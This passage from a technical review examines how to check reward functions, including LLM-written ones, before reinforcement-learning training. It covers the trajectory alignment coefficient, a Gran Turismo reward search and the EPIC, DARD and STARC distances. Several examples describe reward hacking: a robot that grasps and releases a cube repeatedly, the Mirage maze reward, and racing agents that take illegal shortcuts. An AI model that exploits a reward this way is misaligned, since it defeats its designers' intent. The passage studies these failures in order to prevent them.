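$P$ is the number of concordant pairs, which the person and the reward function order the same way, and $Q$ is the number of discordant pairs, which they order in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the person. This version of the measure, tau-b, ranges from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). A reward function that orders pairs at random scores about 0.

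With three concordant pairs, one discordant pair and no ties, the coefficient is $(3-1)/\sqrt{4 \times 4} = 0.5$. Adding a fifth pair that the person ranks but the reward function scores as a tie lowers it to $2/\sqrt{5 \times 4} \approx 0.45$.

Without ties, the coefficient is just another way of writing the share of pairs in the right order. If that share is $a = P/(P+Q)$, then

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{P+Q} = a - (1-a) = 2a - 1$$

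A coefficient of 0.5 therefore means 75% of the pairs are in order. CARD's threshold of 0.8, if it is a fraction of pairs, corresponds to a coefficient of 0.6.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the measure with a driving example. A reward function gives a return of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The comparison also includes a gamble with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash, whose expected return is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$. The reward function ranks the gamble above staying parked, but a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. The coefficient weights all pairs equally, even though the discordant pair is the most important for safety.

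The researchers also prove that some harmless changes to a reward function do not change the coefficient. One is potential-based shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function that scores states. Designers use it to speed up learning because it does not change which policy is best. Over an endless trajectory, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$ at the start. The returns of two trajectories with the same starting state therefore shift by the same amount and keep their order.

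Adding a constant to every reward is harmless for the same reason, as long as the trajectories never end. If they stop at different times, the longer one gains more. CARD's averaging addresses this problem.

### Choosing between reward functions

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had studied, researched or applied reinforcement learning. They used the Hungry-Thirsty task, which is based on the small world where Singh and colleagues searched for rewards for a simulated animal. The agent moves around a four-by-four grid with food and water in the corners. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry.

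Participants first saw 12 trajectories in order of quality, supposedly ranked by a domain expert. They then had to pick the reward function in each pair that better matched the expert's preferences. They did this under three conditions: with the reward functions alone, with the coefficient for each, and with the coefficient plus a plot of where the rankings differed.

| | Reward functions only | With coefficient | With coefficient and plot |
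|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the reward that trained better policies | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Reported workload (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time in seconds | 661 | 334 | 393 |

The differences in accuracy and workload are statistically significant, but those in time are not. The times also exclude the time the expert would spend ranking the trajectories.

The study made the choice easier than it would often be in practice. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, so the coefficient was based on the same measure used to judge participants' choices. Most of the choices were also between a workable reward function and a useless one. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained with the worse function averaged fewer than two steps without hunger, compared with roughly 30 to 50 for the better one. The results are good evidence that the coefficient helps people avoid bad reward functions,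 but weaker evidence that it can distinguish between two decent ones.

### Tuning eight weights by hand

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave practitioners the harder job of setting a reward function's weights from scratch. The environment was Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft must land between two flags. The reward had eight components: distance to the pad, speed, tilt, leg contact, use of each of the two engine types, crashing, and landing safely.

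One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips. Participants watched 15 of these pairs, then adjusted the weights as often as they liked. All 11 could see the return their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient.

The researchers then trained five agents on each participant's final reward. On average, agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the participant had seen the coefficient and 20% when they had not. Average reported workload was 2.81 with the coefficient and 4.07 without it. Both differences are statistically significant, but the groups are small and landing rates varied widely within them. Without the coefficient, one participant's agents landed 99% of the time and the other four participants' agents never landed. With it, three participants' agents landed at least 99% of the time, while the others' landed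 60%, 17% and 0% of the time. The work was tedious in both groups, with about 44 adjustments per person with the coefficient and 50 without.

The final coefficients also did not reliably predict training success. Agents trained on one participant's reward, which had a coefficient of 0.68, never landed on the pad, while agents trained on another's, which had 0.62, always did. The two rewards gave identical weights to distance, leg contact, crashing and safe landing. The one that failed also penalised engine use, and it penalised tilting ten times as heavily as the other did. These penalties may have discouraged the lander from using its engines while it was still learning to control them. A third participant gave weight only to safe landing. That reward reached a coefficient of 0.73, but its agents landed on the pad in only 17% of attempts, probably because an untrained lander rarely lands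 safely by chance.

### Computing the weights from preferences

Because tuning by hand took so many attempts, Muslimani and colleagues went on to compute the weights directly from the expert's preferences. The usual way to do this is with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength $b$ and predicts the outcome of a comparison:

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{b_i}}{e^{b_i} + e^{b_j}}$$

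Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the stronger side's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. A trajectory's strength is its total reward under the current weights. Training with the standard cross-entropy loss adjusts the weights to make the person's choices as probable as possible. A choice to which the model gives a very low probability has a large effect on the weights, even if the person made a mistake.

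The coefficient cannot serve directly as a training loss, because it changes in jumps. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every pair in the same order, so there is no indication of which way to move. The researchers therefore replaced the jumps with a smooth curve and called the result Soft-TAC:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\,y \tanh(\alpha\, \Delta G)\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if the second, $\Delta G$ is the first return minus the second, and $\alpha$ controls the steepness of the curve. $\tanh$ rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. If the return difference is large and has the opposite sign to the label, the pair lies on the flat part of the curve and has almost no effect on the weights. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but a correct label could also have little effect if the starting weights misorder the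 pair badly enough.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that the best weights stay the same as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong. The proof assumes an infinitely steep curve and a model that can satisfy all the true preferences. The experiments set $\alpha$ to 1, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them.

On Lunar Lander, the weights from Soft-TAC led to successful landings in 72% of attempts, and those from cross-entropy in 60%. With five training runs each, that difference could easily be due to chance. The environment's default reward reached 100%.

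The method did better in Gran Turismo 7. To teach fast driving, the researchers fitted the weight on progress along the track, using 1,429 comparisons of trajectories from the game's built-in drivers, labelled by lap time. Soft-TAC gave a weight of about 7 and cross-entropy about 0.5, compared with a default of 1. The agents' best laps averaged 270.0 seconds with Soft-TAC, 277.5 with cross-entropy and 275.7 with the default weight. Soft-TAC also produced more distinct driving styles from a separate set of 118 human preferences for aggressive or timid driving. The racing results come from three training runs per method. In both the Lunar Lander and racing experiments, someone had already chosen the reward components.

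### One search in the racing system

Ma and colleagues let a language model choose the components as well. They compare their system with GT Sophy, a racing agent that has beaten top human players. Specialists in reinforcement learning and game design refined GT Sophy's reward function over a long period. The new system received only the goal, "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", and definitions of the variables that describe the cars and the track. It did not see the simulator's code, but the researchers made sure the variables had clear names and comments.

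One search has four rounds, each with the following steps.

1. GPT-4o writes ten reward programs, describing the components in words before coding them. It repairs any program that crashes on randomly chosen states, using the error message.
2. The filter calculates each program's coefficient on the stored preferences and keeps the five highest.
3. A learning algorithm trains one policy under each of the five.
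4. GPT-4.1 compares every pair of new agents. It views 15-second clips from both, along with frame-by-frame data from the game, and describes what each agent does.
5. A language model reads the descriptions for the whole pair and names the better agent. It cannot declare a tie.
6. A Bradley–Terry model ranks the five agents, and the system stores the ten new preferences with their trajectories.
7. A person watches the top agent and comments on its driving. GPT-4o receives the comments in the next round, together with the winning program and its component values during training.

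The ranking step uses a Bradley–Terry model, which gives the agents the strengths that make the comparison results most probable. These strengths are not returns. The system compares each pair of agents exactly once, so ranking them by strength gives the same order as counting wins. The model would be more useful if the system compared some pairs several times and others not at all.

The filter computes the coefficient as $2P/|D| - 1$, the formula without ties, where $P$ is the number of stored preferences that the program reproduces and $|D|$ is the number stored. Like CARD, the filter compares average reward per step instead of returns. It always passes five of the ten programs, whereas CARD uses a threshold. This halves the training in every round, but the system will still train five programs if all ten are poor and discard five if all ten are good.

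A full GT Sophy training run lasts more than 1,500 epochs of 6,000 steps each and takes about ten days on an A100 GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Ma and colleagues shortened the runs within the search to 300 epochs, which would take about two days each at the same rate. Twenty of these runs would take about 40 days of machine time, compared with 80 if they trained with all ten programs in each round. Only the final reward gets 1,500-epoch runs, one for each of three random seeds.

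From the second round on, each policy starts from random weights but draws a fifth of its training data from the previous winner's recorded experience. In a test on five of the final rewards, adding this data often sped up early training, but the policies ended up driving about equally well with or without it.

### How the agents compare with GT Sophy

The final agents started last in four-lap races against 19 built-in drivers. Some agents gained places by taking illegal shortcuts, so the researchers limited the time an agent could spend in contact with other cars and off the track. They trained five GT Sophy agents and set each limit at the longest time any of the five recorded. An agent that exceeded either limit counted as finishing last.

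The researchers ran ten searches with the full system and ten with each of two reduced versions. The first reduced version wrote a single reward program per round and trained an agent with it, as in Text2Reward. The second kept the ten programs per round but replaced the person's comments with a language model's description of the top agent's driving.

| | Full system | One program per round | No human comments | GT Sophy |
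|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final agents within both limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | All, by definition |
| Better average finish than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – |
| Best agent's average distance from the leader | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m | 318 m |

A human player with over 25 years' experience of the series averaged 549 metres behind the leader. The system can therefore produce an excellent racing agent, but seven of its ten searches did not beat GT Sophy, and the table gives distances only for the best search of each kind.

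The full system's advantage over the single-program version is hard to interpret. Three successes against one could be luck, and the full system trained 20 short policies per search while the single-program version trained four. Ma and colleagues did not give the single-program version extra rounds to compensate. Human effort was equal, though, since the person watches one agent per round in both cases.

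Human comments made a much larger difference. A search that tried one program at a time usually produced an agent within the limits if it received comments, while a search without them rarely did, even with ten programs per round. The average performance of the rewards with and without comments also diverged as the rounds went on. The system replaced the numerical task score that Eureka needs, but it still depended on a person, in these experiments one of the researchers, who could recognise unfair driving and say what was wrong. The system also taught agents to race in reverse and to drift through corners, with one search for each. The researchers had no hand-built agent to compare these with, so they relied on people's judgement of the driving.

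### What the filter contributed

None of the comparisons removes only the filter. One way to do that would be, for example, to train five randomly chosen programs out of the ten. A separate test suggests that the filter made little difference.

For this test, Ma and colleagues pooled the 400 preferences from all ten searches and drew random subsets of different sizes. They used each subset to calculate coefficients for the programs that had already been used to train agents, then checked how often the program with the higher coefficient had produced the preferred agent. The predictions were clearly better than chance only with about 100 preferences.

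No search came close to that number. The filter has no preferences in the first round, 10 in the second, 20 in the third and 30 in the fourth. Ma and colleagues conclude that the filter was unlikely to have helped much. With ten preferences, the coefficient can take only eleven values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so many of the ten candidates will tie. The ten preferences also come from just five trajectories, so they vary less than ten separate pairs would.

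The threshold of 100 may even be too low. The subsets could include comparisons involving the same agents whose results were being predicted. An agent usually earns a high return under the program that trained it, so a program will tend to order a pair correctly if its own agent won and incorrectly if its own agent lost. A new candidate in a real search has no trained agent yet, so the filter would not have this advantage.

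Errors in the preferences make the task even harder. Ten people who knew the game compared agents from ten of the search rounds. They agreed with each other on 78.5% of comparisons, and the automatic judge agreed with them on 74.1%. Its agreement fell to 71.5% without the video and to 63.0% without the game data, so it relied mainly on the game data. Because 74.1% agreement corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.48, a reward program that ordered every pair as the people did would score only about 0.48 against the stored preferences.

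The candidates were also very similar. All 200 programs the researchers analysed contained terms for avoiding collisions, staying on the track and moving forward. By adjusting only the weights, the researchers could make almost all of them correlate nearly perfectly with the best one. The filter mostly had to choose between weightings of similar terms, and a few comparisons between very different drivers provide little information about which weighting is better.

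### Preferences between weaker agents

More preferences would not help if they concerned the wrong behaviour. The stored trajectories come from agents trained for 300 epochs, which had probably not finished learning, while the final agent trains for five times as long. In an invented example, two reward programs both give one point per unit of progress, but program A deducts 0.1 points for each second of contact with another car, and program B deducts 5.

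| | Progress | Seconds of contact | Reward under A | Reward under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early agent 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Early agent 2 | 30 | 2 | 29.8 | 20 |
| Later agent 1 | 90 | 8 | 89.2 | 50 |
| Later agent 2 | 85 | 1 | 84.9 | 80 |

Early agent 1 is both faster and cleaner than early agent 2, so A and B both rank it higher, as any sensible judge would. If the store contains only comparisons of this kind, both programs get a perfect coefficient. Among the later agents, A ranks the one that pushes through traffic above the one that races cleanly, and B does the reverse. Someone who cared about sportsmanship would want B, but the early comparisons give the filter no basis for choosing it over A.

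Old preferences could also favour the wrong reward. Among clumsy drivers, those that stay away from other cars may well be the best, because every attempt to overtake ends in a collision. A reward program that penalised closeness to other cars would then agree with the stored preferences, but it would discourage a skilled agent from overtaking. Similarly, the expert who labelled Lunar Lander preferred a lander that crashed quickly to one that hovered first when both failed, because the quick crash wasted less fuel. That is reasonable for two failures, but too many such pairs could favour a reward that discourages hovering even when hovering would lead to a landing.

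The filter also affects the evidence it uses later. Only the programs it passes are used to train agents, so the store never includes the driving a rejected program would have taught. A wrong preference from an early round stays in the store and counts as much as a new one.

To get a reliable coefficient, Muslimani and colleagues recommend using different kinds of trajectories, for example from partly trained agents with different rewards or from human demonstrations. Their 12 Hungry-Thirsty trajectories were split evenly among low, medium and high scores, and the best scored 90, compared with an average of about 96 for an optimal policy. In that small environment, coefficients from 12 such trajectories had a correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200. A racing search, however, has no high-scoring trajectories when it begins.

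Ma and colleagues suggest starting with a ready-made set of preferences, or collecting more through larger batches and extra rounds. They did not test how the skill of the stored agents affects the filter. Larger batches and extra rounds would add mostly half-trained agents, and training them fully would use up the time the filter is supposed to save. Recordings of GT Sophy would provide skilled driving without extra training, but its hand-built reward would then influence the search.

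## What a correct ranking of stored trajectories does and does not guarantee

CARD, PROF and the Gran Turismo filter all evaluate a new reward program by how it orders recorded behaviour. Policy training then searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward, which may not be in the recordings. The check can therefore accept a program that trains a bad policy or reject one that would train a good policy.

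### Behaviour that nobody recorded

In an invented example, a robot arm has to drop a cube into a bin. The reward program gives 1 point each time the gripper closes on the cube and 5 points when the cube lands in the bin, which ends the attempt.

| Behaviour | In the store? | Steps | Grasps | Total reward | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the cube in the bin | Yes | 50 | 1 | 6 | 0.12 |
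| Picks up the cube and drops it elsewhere | Yes | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Never touches the cube | Yes | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks up the cube and lets go, over and over | No | 100 | 25 | 25 | 0.25 |

The program ranks the stored success above both stored failures by both total and average reward, so it passes. But a robot that keeps grasping and releasing the cube earns about four times as much reward as one that completes the task. Training is likely to find this behaviour, because every extra grasp raises the return and a policy that can grasp once needs to learn little more to repeat it. CARD would then store the new trajectories as failures and could catch the same fault in later revisions, but it would already have used a training run on the faulty reward.

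In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) deliberately built a flawed reward, named Mirage, for a maze where a simulated ball has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the reference reward everywhere except near one spot on the other side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The returns under the two rewards correlated almost perfectly on an expert's trajectories, above 0.99 on random exploration, and at about 0.94 on a mixture of the two. Yet policies trained with Mirage averaged −30.4 under the reference reward, compared with −5.19 for policies trained with the reference reward.

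More varied trajectories help, but no fixed set covers everything a policy might learn. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a test set can validate a reward only on the kind of data it contains, and that optimising the reward necessarily changes the data. Full training has a similar limit, because a reward that ranks three places A, C, B trains the same behaviour as one that ranks them A, B, C until something blocks the way to A.

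### Large success bonuses

A large bonus for completing the task can hide any fault in the rest of a reward program. Suppose successful attempts take 40 steps and failed ones take 100, and the program gives between −0.5 and 0.5 at each step as guidance. A completion bonus of 100 adds an average of 2.5 per step to each success. Even if the guidance gives every success the minimum and every failure the maximum, successes average 2.0 per step and failures 0.5, so ranking by average reward still places every success above every failure.

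Any guidance at all would therefore pass, including guidance with the wrong sign that rewards the gripper for moving away from the object. In general, if the guidance lies between $-c$ and $c$ and no success takes longer than $T$ steps, a bonus $B$ guarantees a perfect score on a per-step check whenever

$$\frac{B}{T} - c > c, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad B > 2cT$$

In this example, anything above 40 is enough.

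An untrained robot almost never earns the bonus, so it learns from the guidance. If the sign of the guidance is reversed, the robot learns to stay away from the object. Completing the task may still be the best policy under such a program, but the robot is unlikely to discover it. The Lunar Lander participant who rewarded only safe landings had a milder version of this problem: the coefficient was fairly high, but there were few landings.

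Raising the bonus is also the easiest way for a language model to respond to feedback that too many pairs are out of order. Because CARD's programs return each component separately, a designer could repeat the ranking without the bonus. A poor result would be a reason to examine the guidance but wouldn't prove a fault, because without the bonus, a program that penalises energy use may reward an idle robot more than one that works hard and succeeds.

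### Potential-based shaping

Ranking checks can also reject good rewards, especially when the program includes potential-based shaping, which adds the term $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ without changing the best policy. If the potential $\Phi$ is higher near the goal, the agent gains reward by moving closer and loses about as much by moving back, so it gains nothing by going in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that any other added term can change the best policy in some environments. For instance, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in loops because it could collect the same shaping reward repeatedly. In the cube example, replacing the grasping bonus with a potential of 1 while the gripper holds the cube would make the robot lose the point each time it let go.

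*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) gives another explanation of why this kind of shaping is harmless. An algorithm that estimates each action's return makes the same updates with shaping as it would without shaping if the potential were added to its initial estimates.

A stored trajectory has to stop somewhere, however, and the shaping terms may not have cancelled by then. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the shaped return of a trajectory with $N$ steps is

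$$G' = G + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In an invented task, the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The potential is 5 close to the goal and 0 everywhere else, including the terminal state that the robot enters on success. The discount factor is so close to 1 that it has little effect over 100 steps.

| 100-step trajectory | Original reward | Added by shaping | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
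| Failure that times out close to the goal | 0 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Success on the last step | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The check ranks the failure above the success and counts the pair as an error by the program. With a discount factor of 0.99, the averages are about 0.018 for the failure and 0.004 for the success, so the order is still wrong. Both trajectories have 100 steps, so dividing by length does not change the order.

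Whether the check is wrong depends on what the time limit means. If the limit only cuts off the recording of a task that would have continued, the program is fine. A robot that stays near the goal loses a little reward at every step, because $\gamma \times 5 - 5$ is slightly negative. Over an endless trajectory these losses cancel the 5 points, so reaching the goal is still the best policy.

If the time limit ends the task itself, the robot keeps the 5 points and earns more by stopping just short of the goal than by reaching it. The check would then be correct to flag a problem. Grześ prevents this problem by requiring the potential to be zero in whatever state an attempt ends, including at a time-out. In his example, one of two possible end states gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With a discount factor near 1,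 the agent gets about 110 for the better ending and 1,000 for the worse one.

Setting the final potential to zero would also correct the ranking in the table, because the failure would then average 0. But whoever runs the check would have to know which part of the program is a potential, and generated code may not make that clear.

Muslimani and colleagues' proof that shaping leaves the trajectory alignment coefficient unchanged applies only to endless trajectories. Both sides of each comparison must also have the same distribution of starting states, although different comparisons can start in different places. If the two sides of a comparison start differently, some potential will reverse their order, so the researchers fixed the agent's starting position and the locations of the food and water when they recorded their 12 Hungry-Thirsty trajectories. But the recordings stopped after 200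 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.99, about 13% of the final state's potential would remain in the return.

Different starting states can have a large effect. Gleave and colleagues compared two equivalent rewards, which differed only by shaping, in a task where an agent starts at a random position on a line. The distance between the rewards was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means perfectly correlated returns and 1 means opposite returns.

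### Wrong labels

A good reward can also fail because the preferences are wrong. Suppose a check has 20 independent pairs of trajectories, and let $p$ be the probability that the reward agrees with the label on any one pair. The probability of at least $m$ agreements is

$$\sum_{k=m}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{20-k}$$

A reward that orders every pair perfectly agrees with a label whenever the label is right, so $p$ is the accuracy of the labels. A reward that orders pairs at random has $p = 0.5$. These are the chances of passing:

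| Pass mark | Perfect reward, labels 90% accurate | Perfect reward, labels 75% accurate | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 99.8% | 79% | 5.8% |
| 16 of 20 | 96% | 41% | 0.6% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% | 9% | 0.02% |

With a pass mark of 16, a check based on labels that are 75% accurate rejects a perfect reward more often than it accepts it. That accuracy is realistic for a complicated goal, since the automatic judge in Gran Turismo agreed with people on 74.1% of comparisons. A reliable success flag should be much more accurate, which makes a strict pass mark safer for CARD.

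Adding more pairs would make a perfect reward less likely to pass if the pass mark stayed above the accuracy of the labels. With 100 pairs, a pass mark of 80 and labels that are 75% accurate, a perfect reward passes only about 15% of the time. A designer who adds pairs would also have to lower the pass mark.

The Gran Turismo filter has no pass mark and keeps the five best programs, but wrong labels still make good and mediocre programs harder to tell apart. If a reward orders a share $a$ of the pairs correctly and a share $q$ of the labels are right, with independent errors, the expected agreement is

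$$aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

If 75% of the labels are correct, a reward function that orders every pair correctly agrees with 75% of them, and one that orders 80% of the pairs correctly agrees with 65%. A difference of 20 percentage points in accuracy therefore appears as a difference of only 10 in agreement with the labels.

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs that share a trajectory are not. Five successes and four failures also make 20 pairs, but from only nine trajectories. A reward that ranked these nine in random order would get at least 16 pairs right 9.5% of the time, about 16 times as often as with independent pairs. A single wrong label can also affect more pairs. If one of the four labelled failures is really the best success, a perfect reward ranks it above all five labelled successes, so it gets only 15 of the 20 pairs right and falls short of the required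 16.

### Comparing a reward with a reference

Instead of ranking trajectories, researchers can compare two reward functions directly on individual transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Gleave and colleagues developed a distance for this, named EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which needs no policy training. It first removes any potential-based shaping from both rewards:

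$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

$S$ and $S'$ are states drawn independently from the same distribution, and $A$ is a random action. If shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, the expectation subtracts the same amount, so two rewards that differ only by shaping become identical.

EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for perfectly negatively correlated ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant does not change the distance.

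For environments with finitely many states and actions, Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on the regret, the return lost by using the wrong reward. Let $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$ be optimal policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, and let $G_{R_A}$ be the expected return under $R_A$. Then

$$G_{R_A}(\pi_A^*) - G_{R_A}(\pi_B^*) \;\le\; \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

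where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the size of the reward. $K$ measures how well the sampled transitions cover the two policies. At every time step, neither policy may make any transition more than $K$ times as likely as it is in the sample distribution. If an optimal policy uses a transition that the sample distribution leaves out, no finite $K$ exists and the guarantee disappears. It is also loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of size 1 and $K$ at its minimum of 1, a distance of 0.01 guarantees only that the loss is no more than 16.

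In practice the distances were more informative than the bound, except for Mirage. These are results from the maze, with returns measured under the reference reward:

| Reward used for training | EPIC distance, random exploration | EPIC distance, expert | EPIC distance, both | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
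| Inferred from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Random exploration rarely reaches the mirage, and the expert reaches it even less often. Mirage has a large distance only under the mixture, because some of the mixture's trajectories pass the wall and then stray from the goal.

#### DARD and STARC

EPIC's first step pairs states at random, which can produce impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A reward learned by a neural network may give almost any value on those transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses a model of the environment to draw next states that are possible or nearly so. In a simulated robot-arm task, policies scored 82.3 when trained with a reward fitted to labels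 and 32.8 when trained with one fitted to preferences. On transitions from random actions, the preference-fitted reward was nonetheless slightly closer to the reference under EPIC, at a distance of 0.165 compared with 0.182 for the label-fitted reward. Under DARD, the label-fitted reward was correctly closer, at 0.050 compared with 0.064.

LLM-written rewards may benefit less from this correction, because a program that computes a distance between two points is less likely than a neural network to give nonsense for impossible transitions. They may also expose DARD's main weakness, the sensitivity to noise that Wulfe and colleagues found when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards. Rewards are similar in this way when a robot moves in small time steps and its reward is a smooth function of distance.

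STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) has the strongest guarantees. From each of the two rewards, it removes shaping and any variation between possible next states that doesn't change the average for each state and action. It then rescales both rewards to a standard size and measures the distance between them. This distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

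Skalse and colleagues prove that if $R_2$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R_1, R_2)$$

where $J_1$ is expected return under $R_1$, $d$ is the STARC distance and $U$ is a constant. This covers any change of policy that $R_2$ approves of, including one in which training stops short of the optimum. It also measures the loss against the gap between the best and worst policies, which EPIC's bound does not do. They prove a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some such change would do real harm. EPIC cannot provide a lower bound because it ignores how the environment works. If actions had no effect on what happened next, every policy would be equally good and even opposite rewards would cause no regret.

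The proofs apply to finite environments. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, STARC's correlation with regret was 0.856, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates from samples were less accurate in a continuous robot-arm task. Two rewards that differed only by shaping had an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of 0, while opposite rewards had 1.71. The estimates still ranked the tested rewards in the expected order, but a fixed cut-off for acceptance could easily have led to a wrong decision. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity (2025)* addresses the related problem of comparing rewards when few transitions are available.

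#### The missing reference

All three distances compare one reward with another, so screening candidates with them requires a reference reward already known to be good. Benchmarks have one, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses EPIC distances to track rewards across revisions. But a designer with such a reward could usually train with it and would have little need for a language model to write another. Muslimani and colleagues make an exception for designers who want to add shaping to an existing reward.

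Gleave and colleagues suggest that, without a reference, people could compare candidate rewards with each other and look for clusters. Rewards that agree despite coming from different methods or data are more likely to be right. Agreement between programs written by one language model is weaker evidence, because the programs may share a mistake.

Even with a reference reward, a distance of zero does not mean that two rewards train policies equally well. Wulfe and colleagues trained policies with a reference reward and with a shaped version of it, on a task where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. EPIC and DARD both gave the two rewards a distance of zero, but policies trained with the reference reward averaged 9.61 and those trained with the shaped version averaged 12.0.

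## R*, ROSKA and LaRes: refitting weights and reusing policies instead of starting again

Ranking checks can reject a bad reward before training, but they do not shorten the next training run. Other systems make the revision itself more efficient. R* and URDP use the language model to write the reward components and a numerical method to set their weights. ROSKA starts each training run from a partly trained policy, and LaRes trains several policies on the same stored experience. CoRe, the most recent of these systems, selects reward programs by how well they agree with preferences and trains a neural network to supply what the code leaves out.

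Many faults in LLM-written reward functions lie only in the weights. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran Eureka on tasks from Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs many copies of a robot on one GPU. On 23% of the tasks, a later round produced a worse reward than an earlier one. In 75% of those cases, the language model had changed only the components' weights. On the humanoid task, it kept switching between a few sets of weights.

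### Fitting the weights to preferences

R* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between a language model and a numerical method. It keeps a population of reward programs built from interchangeable modules. The language model rewrites modules, and a crossover step swaps them between programs. R* sets the numbers in a program by fitting them to preferences it collects between short trajectory segments.

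Preference learning of this kind normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, as in the Lunar Lander experiments. Let $\phi_k(\sigma)$ be the total of component $k$ over segment $\sigma$, so that the segment's return is $G(\sigma) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(\sigma)$. For a pair in which $\sigma^+$ is the preferred segment, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\log p, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(\sigma^+) - G(\sigma^-))}}$$

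One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes each weight by

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k + \eta\,(1-p)\,\big[\phi_k(\sigma^+) - \phi_k(\sigma^-)\big]$$

A weight rises if its component was larger in the preferred segment and falls if it was smaller.

In an invented example, a robot arm has to lift a cube. Its reward has a reaching component and a lifting component, both with weight 1. In the labelled pair, a segment where the arm lifts the cube is preferred to one where the arm hovers next to the cube.

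| Segment | Reaching total | Lifting total | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts the cube (preferred) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5.07 |
| Hovers next to the cube | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4.25 |

Before the update, $p$ is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. With a step size of 0.1, the reaching weight falls to $1 - 0.1 \times 0.73 \times 4 = 0.71$ and the lifting weight rises to $1 + 0.1 \times 0.73 \times 3 = 1.22$. These weights put the pair in the right order, raising $p$ to 0.70 and lowering the loss to 0.36.

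The calculation needs only the stored component totals, so it takes almost no compute compared with a training run. Refitting repairs this program, which a screening check could only have rejected. But refitting cannot add a missing component. If the program had no lifting term, refitting could only lower the reaching weight, and a negative weight would make the reward push the arm away from the cube.

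Once the weights order every labelled pair correctly, doubling them all lowers the loss further without changing any ranking, so the fit needs a limit on their size or an early stop. Like any ranking check, the fit covers only recorded behaviour.

### Five critics and a vote

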